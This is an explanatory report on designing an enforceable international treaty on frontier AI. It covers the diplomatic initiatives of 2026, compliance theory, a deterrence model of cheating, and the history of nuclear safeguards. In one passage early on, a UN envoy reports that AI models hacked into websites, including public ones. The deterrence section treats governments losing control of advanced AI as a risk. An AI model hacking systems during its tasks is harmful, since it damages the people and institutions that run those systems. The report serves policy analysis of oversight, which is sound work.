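# How an international AI treaty could be made enforceable: the organisation, its mandate and control of the chip supply chain

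## What an AI treaty would have to do, and where governments stand

In an international AI treaty, governments would accept legal limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence and checks on their compliance. Several governments, scientists and campaign groups want such a treaty, but none exists as of December 2026. Governments have issued declarations, opened dialogues and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, and the Council of Europe has written a convention on AI and human rights. None of these measures limits how powerful an AI system a state or its companies may build.

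A treaty is enforceable to the extent that other states can detect a breach and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Governments did not try to meet this demanding standard in most of what they agreed on in 2026.

### Basic terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. A government that signs one usually signals only that it intends to join. The state must then ratify the treaty, meaning that it formally consents to the text, in many countries after a vote in parliament. Its obligations begin once it has ratified and the treaty has enough ratifications to enter into force. A state that has accepted a treaty as binding is a party to it. Other states, called non-parties, may lawfully do what the treaty forbids.

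A commitment is binding if breaking it violates international law. A non-binding commitment, such as a joint declaration, is a political promise, and a government that breaks it mainly risks its own reputation. Whether anyone can check compliance is a separate question. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, binds its parties but has no inspectors.

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model.

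Engineers often estimate the size of a training run at six FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 475 years, and ten thousand of them would take a little over 17 days. People who think about treaties are interested in chips because a run of this size needs thousands of them, with buildings and electricity to match, and inspectors can count hardware more easily than they can track ideas or code.

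### Why some want a treaty and others reject one

A company that spends three extra months on testing lets its rivals gain three months on it. States face the same problem with each other. Two governments may each prefer that both go carefully, but still race because each expects the other to. A promise to go carefully helps only if each government can check that the other is keeping it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

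AI also causes harm in countries that had no say in building it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in an interview published in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that concern had risen because AI models had hacked into websites, some of them public ones. Gill said that 135 countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 the year before.

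High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thinks an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, but a small state can do little to enforce its own law against a laboratory abroad.

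People who accept all this still want different things. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues from precedent, since governments have managed global risks before, such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Most heads of government ask for much less than a prohibition, usually common testing standards and incident reporting.

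The most important opponent is the United States government. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Donald Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence", said in November that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and he described the technology as "almost completely good". He has also said that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, a treaty would require the leading country to give up a victory. Supporters of a treaty have to dispute the premise, for instance by arguing that the winner might be unable to control what it had built. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham came close to this argument when he wrote that "capabilities may advance faster than our ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

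Other objections seem easier to meet. Developing countries fear that they will miss the benefits of AI, but a treaty could guarantee them access to systems and expertise. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* points out that a new model may take months to build, while negotiations between states take longer. Fixed technical limits would make this a serious problem, which the treaty could reduce by letting its organisation update them.

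The industry has no common position either. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. The accord that Trump had top industry executives sign in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

### The Call for Control and the United Nations

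The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models comes closer than any other text of 2026 to asking for an enforceable regime. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it in New York on 21 September. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three demands. Companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

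The last demand outlines most of the parts of a treaty organisation, but only as something to "explore". The signatories name no threshold and do not say who would verify what, or what the states would do once they had convened. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, founds no agency and creates no testing regime. Nobody can check whether a signatory complies with the Call, and little of it is precise enough to check.

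DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* (2026) counts 22 states as signatories of the Call, but the official Finnish figure, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), is 22 leaders from 20 countries. Those leaders include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not France, Britain, the United States or China. The Call stayed open to others, and by 21 November, according to Gill, 32 states and the Commission supported it.

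Stubb and Støre, who wrote it, have different forums in mind. According to DCNews, Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN's name on it. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take the matter up, because they are more focused. Aguirre (2026), responding in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the appeals at the UN but said the urgency called for "practical solutions".

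The UN's own AI bodies assess evidence and hold discussions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", the United Nations reported. It published its first thematic brief on the day of the Call, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) gives the brief's subject as AI safety and the loss of human control. A treaty body would need such a source of shared technical judgement, but the panel has no role in policing states or laboratories.

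Besides the panel, the UN has the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which its members opened in September 2025 and which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres called it "the world's principal venue for collective focus" on AI. By his count, 111 of the countries that took part in Geneva had never joined an AI debate before. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and taking part places no obligations on governments.

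At a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres and Mottley asked states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Guterres wants the framework within a year. It would cover safety tests, independent evaluation of advanced models and the reporting of serious incidents across borders. Gill had said before the summit that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation, and Guterres would rather have compatible national approaches than a single model.

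Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the outcome as a political appeal without firm funding and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The organisers had left military AI off the agenda. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the follow-up falls to his successor.

### The Paris Call

In a separate effort, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together heads of government, the US Treasury secretary and executives of seven AI companies on 9 November. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Security, which is distinctive because companies signed it too. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish the known risks and limits of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them,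 and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale damage. The non-sensitive results of evaluations are to go into a public repository.

Outsiders could partly check some of this, because they can see whether a laboratory has published its results. But publication depends on the laboratory's cooperation, and the official communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes.

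Macron has since suggested a sanction. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he said the signatories included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This is only a proposal so far, but if a large enough market adopted the condition, it would apply to companies whose governments had signed nothing.

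### Washington and Beijing

A treaty without the United States and China would leave out the two leading AI powers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported by 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

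*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". Both set the next exchange for November at the latest. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. The arrangements are not arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification. Without a right to verify, each side knows only what the other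 chooses to report about an incident or what its own intelligence services find. Such a channel can still help in a crisis, and officials who have used one may find it easier to negotiate something stricter, but it does nothing to stop either side from racing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies. Their public positions on AI were far apart. Trump vowed before the assembled leaders to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Xi called in his meeting with Trump for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

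Trump also acknowledged some danger, saying "we have to watch it". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go further than their countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks, and an oral understanding reported only by one side's minister is very far from an enforceable commitment.

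China's statements on coordination also deserve some skepticism, since they come from state media and commit Beijing to nothing specific. China has an interest at stake too. Xi wants technology to flow openly, and three days before the meeting Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Beijing may well ask for easier access to chips in return for joining any treaty.

China has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that Xi promoted it at the APEC summit in South Korea in late 2025, saying that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its seat. Xi outlined rules and cooperation but did not include inspectors or say whether the rules would be binding.

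### The G20 and the one binding convention

The next test of governments' positions is the G20 summit, which the United States will chair near Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI is one of three main themes, alongside deregulation and energy, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The summit is unlikely to produce new institutions. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

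Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four principles: people must be able to intervene in AI systems, developers must be transparent, independent experts must verify the safeguards, and AI should bring the widest benefit at manageable risk. Independent verification matters most for enforcement. The compact is still a British proposal with no binding force, and Burnham himself has said that waiting until the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow.

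Only one existing instrument is a treaty in the strict sense. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention enters into force and binds its parties once five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but signing did not make the United States a party.

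The convention obliges parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of the parties, but no international inspector checks those reports on site. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also sets no limit on training runs or model capabilities. Although the convention is binding, it does little to address a race between states, because it does not cover most of the conduct that worries supporters of a treaty.

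### Four decisions for a drafter

An enforceable treaty would first have to define what it forbids. The Call for Control refers to capability thresholds, but a model's capabilities can be tested only after it has been built. Inspectors could estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, but compute only roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. Existing drafts, including a full treaty text that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, have to choose between these measures or combine them.

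The drafter also has to settle who sets the thresholds, revises them as methods improve and rules on whether a party has crossed one. All parties could decide by vote, or the treaty could leave these decisions to a small council in which the major powers hold vetoes, or to a technical staff. The powers that the treaty gives its organisation are its mandate, and governments that already dislike the idea of an oversight body will resist a broad mandate.

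A treaty would also need a way to check compliance. States could declare their data centres and admit inspectors, monitor each other by satellite, or build reporting functions into the chips. Each method reveals information that governments or companies would rather keep private.

The remaining decision is how to penalise a breach: publicity, loss of market access, an end to chip supplies, or something harsher. This choice depends heavily on the other three decisions. If the ban covers something inspectors cannot detect, there will be no finding of a breach to penalise. If the body that makes the finding appears to serve one power, other states will treat the penalty as a pretext and may refuse to apply it.

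## What makes states keep a treaty

Because there is no world police force, a government that breaks a treaty can be penalised only by other states or by courts and agencies in its own country. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about how well such penalties work, and an AI treaty would have to rely on them too.

### Enforcement without police

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that international law can be enforced without police through "outcasting", which means denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland and the medieval Church both used it, and so do most international bodies, which usually rely on their member states to carry it out. Some lawyers say international law is not really law because it has no police, but Hathaway and Shapiro reply that these critics treat the modern state, with its officials and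 prisons, as the only model of enforcement.

In the simplest case, the injured state retaliates. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that wins a case may withdraw concessions from the loser. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend intellectual property obligations worth up to $21 million a year. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. The sum was a small fraction of what it had asked for, and the United States supplied 58.2% of its imports. A small party to an AI treaty that caught a great power cheating would be in much the same position.

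Exclusion by all parties together hurts a violator more than exclusion by one, because the violator loses more partners at once. Parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, must turn away any listed animal or plant that arrives without the right papers, even from a country outside the treaty. Customs officers can do this without a tribunal because they only need to check whether the papers are there. When a breach is more debatable, most regimes have a designated body rule on it first, so that a mistaken accusation does not set off reprisals.

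Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that exclusion has limits as a way to enforce treaties. A state that already trades with almost nobody, such as Burma in their example, has little left to lose. Excluding a state that contributes a lot also hurts the other members, so they may prefer to overlook its violations. Exclusion also depends on detection. Rules against discharging oil at sea long worked poorly because authorities had trouble tracing the pollution to its source.

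They also point out that a boycott needs only the cooperation of those taking part, while an order to a ship to stay in port works only if the crew obeys or somebody stops the ship by force. Halting deliveries of AI chips would be a boycott, but ordering a state to switch off a data centre would depend on that state's obedience.

The United Nations Security Council can oblige every UN member to take part in sanctions. It did so against Libya in 1992, after the Lockerbie bombing. It called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa in 1963 but made it mandatory only in 1977. Any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a resolution. A referral to the Council, which the International Atomic Energy Agency can make in nuclear cases, is therefore of little use against the two states that matter most for AI.

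States enforce much of a treaty day to day through national law. Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, governments certify the tankers that fly their flag, and port authorities elsewhere inspect them and keep substandard ships from sailing. An AI treaty would need something similar, since companies do most AI training. A national regulator can fine a laboratory or revoke its licence, but it is much less useful when its own government is behind the breach.

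How strong an enforcement clause a government accepts depends partly on whom it expects the clause to restrain. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, expect American support mainly where enforcement would change other countries' behaviour a lot and America's very little. They had few cases to work with, since they list only five treaties with international enforcement, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement*. On their hypothesis, the United States would probably reject an enforceable cap on AI training unless it expected the cap to restrain China more than American laboratories.

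### Incapacity or temptation

Scholars disagree about whether penalties are the right tool. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaties most of the time. Governments help write the texts and accept those that suit them, and officials then follow the rules because reconsidering each one would take time and effort. The Chayeses traced most breaches to unclear wording, to governments that lack the money, expertise or control over their own firms to comply, and to the time large changes take. They thought sanctions costly and rarely useful, and proposed managing compliance through reporting, technical help, dispute settlement and persistent questioning.

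The environmental site Earth.Org, in *Lessons for COP30*, puts lack of clarity first among the reasons environmental treaties fail. Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cites some evidence from private contracts that people may be less likely to keep a bargain voluntarily once an outsider enforces it with coercive sanctions.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states have a good record of complying with treaties because most treaties require little of them. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties. Drafters therefore cannot use the success of shallow treaties without penalties to predict how a deep one would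 fare.

Compliance rates alone cannot settle this, because they do not show what governments would have done without a treaty. An AI treaty could contain both shallow and deep obligations. A duty to report large training runs would be fairly shallow for a government that already collects such reports at home. Most failures would probably be the kind the Chayeses described, such as late forms, missing experts and disputes over what counts as one run. A cap below what the leading laboratories already plan would be deep, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have the stronger case there. A drafter can provide help with reporting and attach penalties to the cap.

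### Evidence from 53 treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on the effects of treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified those effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. One study might count child labourers and another trade flows, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

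Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their parties intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences afterwards.

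Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and found that only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that an enforcement mechanism provides for a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. An organisation that only collected and published reports about AI would have no such mechanism.

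Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. Reciprocity probably explains part of this. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that WTO members exchange concessions, so each has something to withdraw. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. In disarmament, every party has an interest in the others' compliance, which is why independent inspection is important. An AI treaty would resemble a disarmament treaty in this respect, unless its drafters added benefits that members could trade and withdraw.

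The findings on enforcement support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, but they are weaker than they look because enforcement clauses were not assigned to treaties at random. States that already intend to comply may be more willing to accept penalties, so treaties with such clauses might succeed because of which states joined. The timing of the effects also casts doubt on how much the penalties themselves matter. Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found much smaller effects after ratification and none after a treaty entered into force. Legal penalties normally apply only once a treaty is in force, so the clause may work partly as a sign of how serious the negotiators were.

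The method has limits. A Z-statistic indicates how clearly an effect stands out from chance variation, not how large it is in practice. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that the lack of a significant effect may also reflect a lack of good studies, and they call for better evidence. The sample is also tiny compared with the more than 250,000 treaties that exist. The team's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that it had planned to compare treaties by enforcement mechanism and number of parties. This makes it less likely that the researchers picked out a lucky result afterwards, although the protocol still counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement.

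Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also did better, and Poirier says this was especially true of forums with fewer than about five countries. He suspects that small groups are more like-minded and feel more accountable. This lends some support to having a few leading AI powers draft a treaty first and invite others later, but the United States and China are hardly like-minded.

### When cheating pays

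A simple calculation shows how detection and penalties depend on each other. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out in time. If others catch it early enough to stop and punish it, it ends up worse off than under compliance by an amount S. Let p be the chance that they catch it in time. Counting compliance as zero, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × S.

The state does better by complying when this is negative, which means that

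p > G / (G + S).

| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the loss when caught | above 9% |
| Equal to the loss | above 50% |
| Three times the loss | above 75% |
| Ten times the loss | above 91% |
| One hundred times the loss | above 99% |

Detection deters cheating only if other states respond to it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank and committed sceptic of arms control, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If other states respond to only 60% of the breaches they discover, p is 0.6 times the chance of discovery. When G equals S, inspectors then need to discover more than 83% of breaches to deter a state, instead of 50%, and if the others respond to fewer than half of the breaches they discover,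 even perfect inspectors cannot deter it.

The chance of detection also depends on how long a breach takes. Suppose inspectors have an independent 10% chance each month of noticing a forbidden project. They would catch a three-month project about 27% of the time and a one-year project about 72% of the time. They would need 23 months to exceed the 91% that a tenfold temptation requires. The breakout time is the time between a state's decision to break the limits and its reaching the forbidden result. Rules that lengthen it therefore partly substitute for better inspections.

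The value of G depends on what a government believes about AI. If it thinks that the first state to build a very advanced system will dominate the others permanently, G is enormous and ordinary sanctions hardly matter. The winner might also be able to ignore any later penalty. Such a government would keep the treaty only if it expected that cheating would almost certainly be detected, and early enough for others to stop the project. It would also demand the same certainty that its rivals would be caught in time. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests this belief, and a treaty that relied on fines or public criticism would not restrain a government that acted on it.

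A government that thinks advanced AI dangerous to itself has less to gain. Let q be the chance that it loses control of the system, W its gain if all goes well and L its loss if control fails. Then

G = (1 − q) × W − q × L.

Suppose a state that builds a banned AI system would gain ten times the penalty for cheating if it kept control of the system, and lose fifty times the penalty if it didn't. With no risk of losing control, the treaty would need a 91% chance of detecting the violation to deter it. With a 10% risk, the state's expected gain from cheating undetected falls to four times the penalty, and the required chance of detection falls to 80%. Above a risk of about 17%, the expected gain is negative, and the state would not build the system even if nobody were watching.

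These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evidence about loss of control could help a treaty as much as more inspectors would. For this to work, a government has to fear losing control of its own project. If it trusts its own engineers and distrusts only its rival's, it is still tempted to cheat and has another reason to hurry. Even a government too frightened to cheat would want inspections, in case another government was less careful.

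### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states seldom let inspectors in, even though detection is valuable. In its model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. The state that could arm weighs the expected gain from new weapons, minus their cost, against the benefits of the deal that it would lose if it were caught. Better monitoring makes that loss more likely.

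If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. But inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable, how good the state's other weapons are, or which officials might be open to recruitment. The monitoring state might then prefer to attack or to build up its own forces. A deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to reassure the monitoring state without making the inspected state unsafe. If the monitoring state needs a 91% chance of detecting cheating, but any inspection with more than a 70% chance would expose the inspected state to attack, no arrangement will satisfy both.

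Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and in Coe and Vaynman's account this contributed to the war in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers had more success in limiting the construction of large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by its own means. They agreed to inspections only where they thought the risk was fairly small, as they eventually did for intermediate-range missiles.

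The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. Domestic politics and hostility were also present, so these cases do not prove that the trade-off explains most failures of arms control. But the theory predicts which weapons states managed to limit, and distrust alone would not explain that pattern.

Inspections have to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to civilian activity. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a warship, but what its chips are doing is much harder to see, because forbidden and permitted training runs use the same machines. Inspectors who examined that work closely might learn commercial secrets or see military projects. Less would be at risk in a commercial data centre in an open society than in a military one in a closed society. *Obstacles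 to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes the same technical challenge for arms control in general, which is to prove compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage.

### Exclusion in the Montreal Protocol

The penalty S is easier to design, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example. It limits each party's production and consumption of substances that damage the ozone layer. The ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing to protect it, so a state could hope to stay outside the treaty, keep its factories running and sell to countries that had cut their own production.

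The Protocol's trade rules take away much of that profit. Under Article 4, parties may trade designated substances only with other parties. A country that stays out loses its customers and suppliers among the members, and it loses more as more countries join. When few states have joined, outsiders can still trade with each other, but once members make up most of the market, joining costs less than staying out. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members.

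Under the same rules, the treaty organisation can suspend the trading rights of a member that violates the treaty, and every other party must then stop trading with it in those substances. As Hathaway and Shapiro note, it would make no sense to answer excess production by damaging the ozone layer in return. The Protocol instead gives members access to a market, a private benefit that the others can withdraw. Suspension requires a formal decision, which makes it harder for one party to use an accusation as an excuse to protect its own industry.

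The Protocol phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Trade restrictions were not the only reason. Industry found substitutes, and poorer countries received extra time and later a fund to help them pay for the change, much as the Chayeses would have advised. The problem was also relatively manageable. In a commentary summarised in Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue that many environmental treaties were designed for more manageable problems than today's, and that most have not been effective.

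An AI treaty could copy the trade rules if members controlled something that outsiders needed and could not soon make. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate. Withholding them would work less well against a state that already had a large stock or could produce its own. There is also no substitute for frontier AI that could compensate countries for giving it up.

### A checklist for an enforceable text

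- Inspectors can observe the forbidden act, and the definition is clear enough that two of them would reach the same finding.
- Inspections are frequent enough to find a breach before it pays off.
- Inspectors see what they need for a finding and as little else as possible.
- A named body rules on alleged breaches by a deadline, and the accused state cannot block the ruling.
- A specific penalty follows the ruling without a new round of negotiation, and the other parties can carry it out without the violator's help.
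- Members receive benefits that they would lose by cheating, and rules on trade with non-parties make it costly to stay outside.
- Each party must pass laws that bind its own companies, and states that lack the experts or money to comply receive help.

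## How nuclear inspections got their authority, and where they failed

People who want inspectors for AI most often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments built up its authority over half a century, usually after something had gone wrong, and each extension bound only the states that agreed to it.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. State Department advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not stop other countries from building their own. As long as governments ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each plant was really for. The advisers' Acheson–Lilienthal Report therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous facility. A government that ran its own enrichment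 plant would then be in breach, whatever reason it gave.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman sent to the United Nations that June, presented a version that added certain punishment for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began, and it would not give up its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

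Each government had a sound reason to refuse the other's proposed sequence. Baruch's would have opened Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, and Moscow's would have required the United States to give up that advantage for a promise that nobody could check. Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same problem if one country were clearly ahead.

The IAEA grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that would keep it peaceful. The agency's Statute, in force since 1957, requires it to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. It also gives inspectors access at all times to places, data and people, but joining the IAEA did not oblige a state to accept inspections. Inspectors could go only where a state had received the agency's help or had agreed to inspections separately,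 typically because the seller of a reactor insisted. They checked that reactor and its fuel, and had no right to enter neighbouring buildings.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, extended inspections to all peaceful uses of nuclear material, but only in some countries. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections, in return for access to civilian technology. The five nuclear powers later volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, from lists they draw up themselves. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

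Each non-nuclear party must also conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which has used the same model text since the early 1970s. The state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors verify the declaration, mostly at agreed points in declared plants. West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and worried about their commercial secrets, pressed for these limits on routine access. If the ordinary information is not enough, the IAEA may ask for a "special inspection" at other locations, but it cannot force its way in if the state refuses.

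### Counting material

The agreements oblige the IAEA to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time. The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share.

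| Material | Significant quantity | Usual detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | one year |

These numbers are conventions, and some physicists think they are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Still, inspectors and governments have a common figure to argue about, and no such figure exists yet for dangerous AI systems.

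To check a plant, inspectors close its books like an auditor:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors can count the sealed fuel rods in a store, so any difference from the records means that a rod is missing. At a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, the measured amount never matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error. If such a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts have an error of 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten "significant quantities" of 8 kg, each roughly enough for a bomb. The yearly accounts alone could never rule out that someone had taken that much, so inspectors also use cameras and seals and take stock more often.

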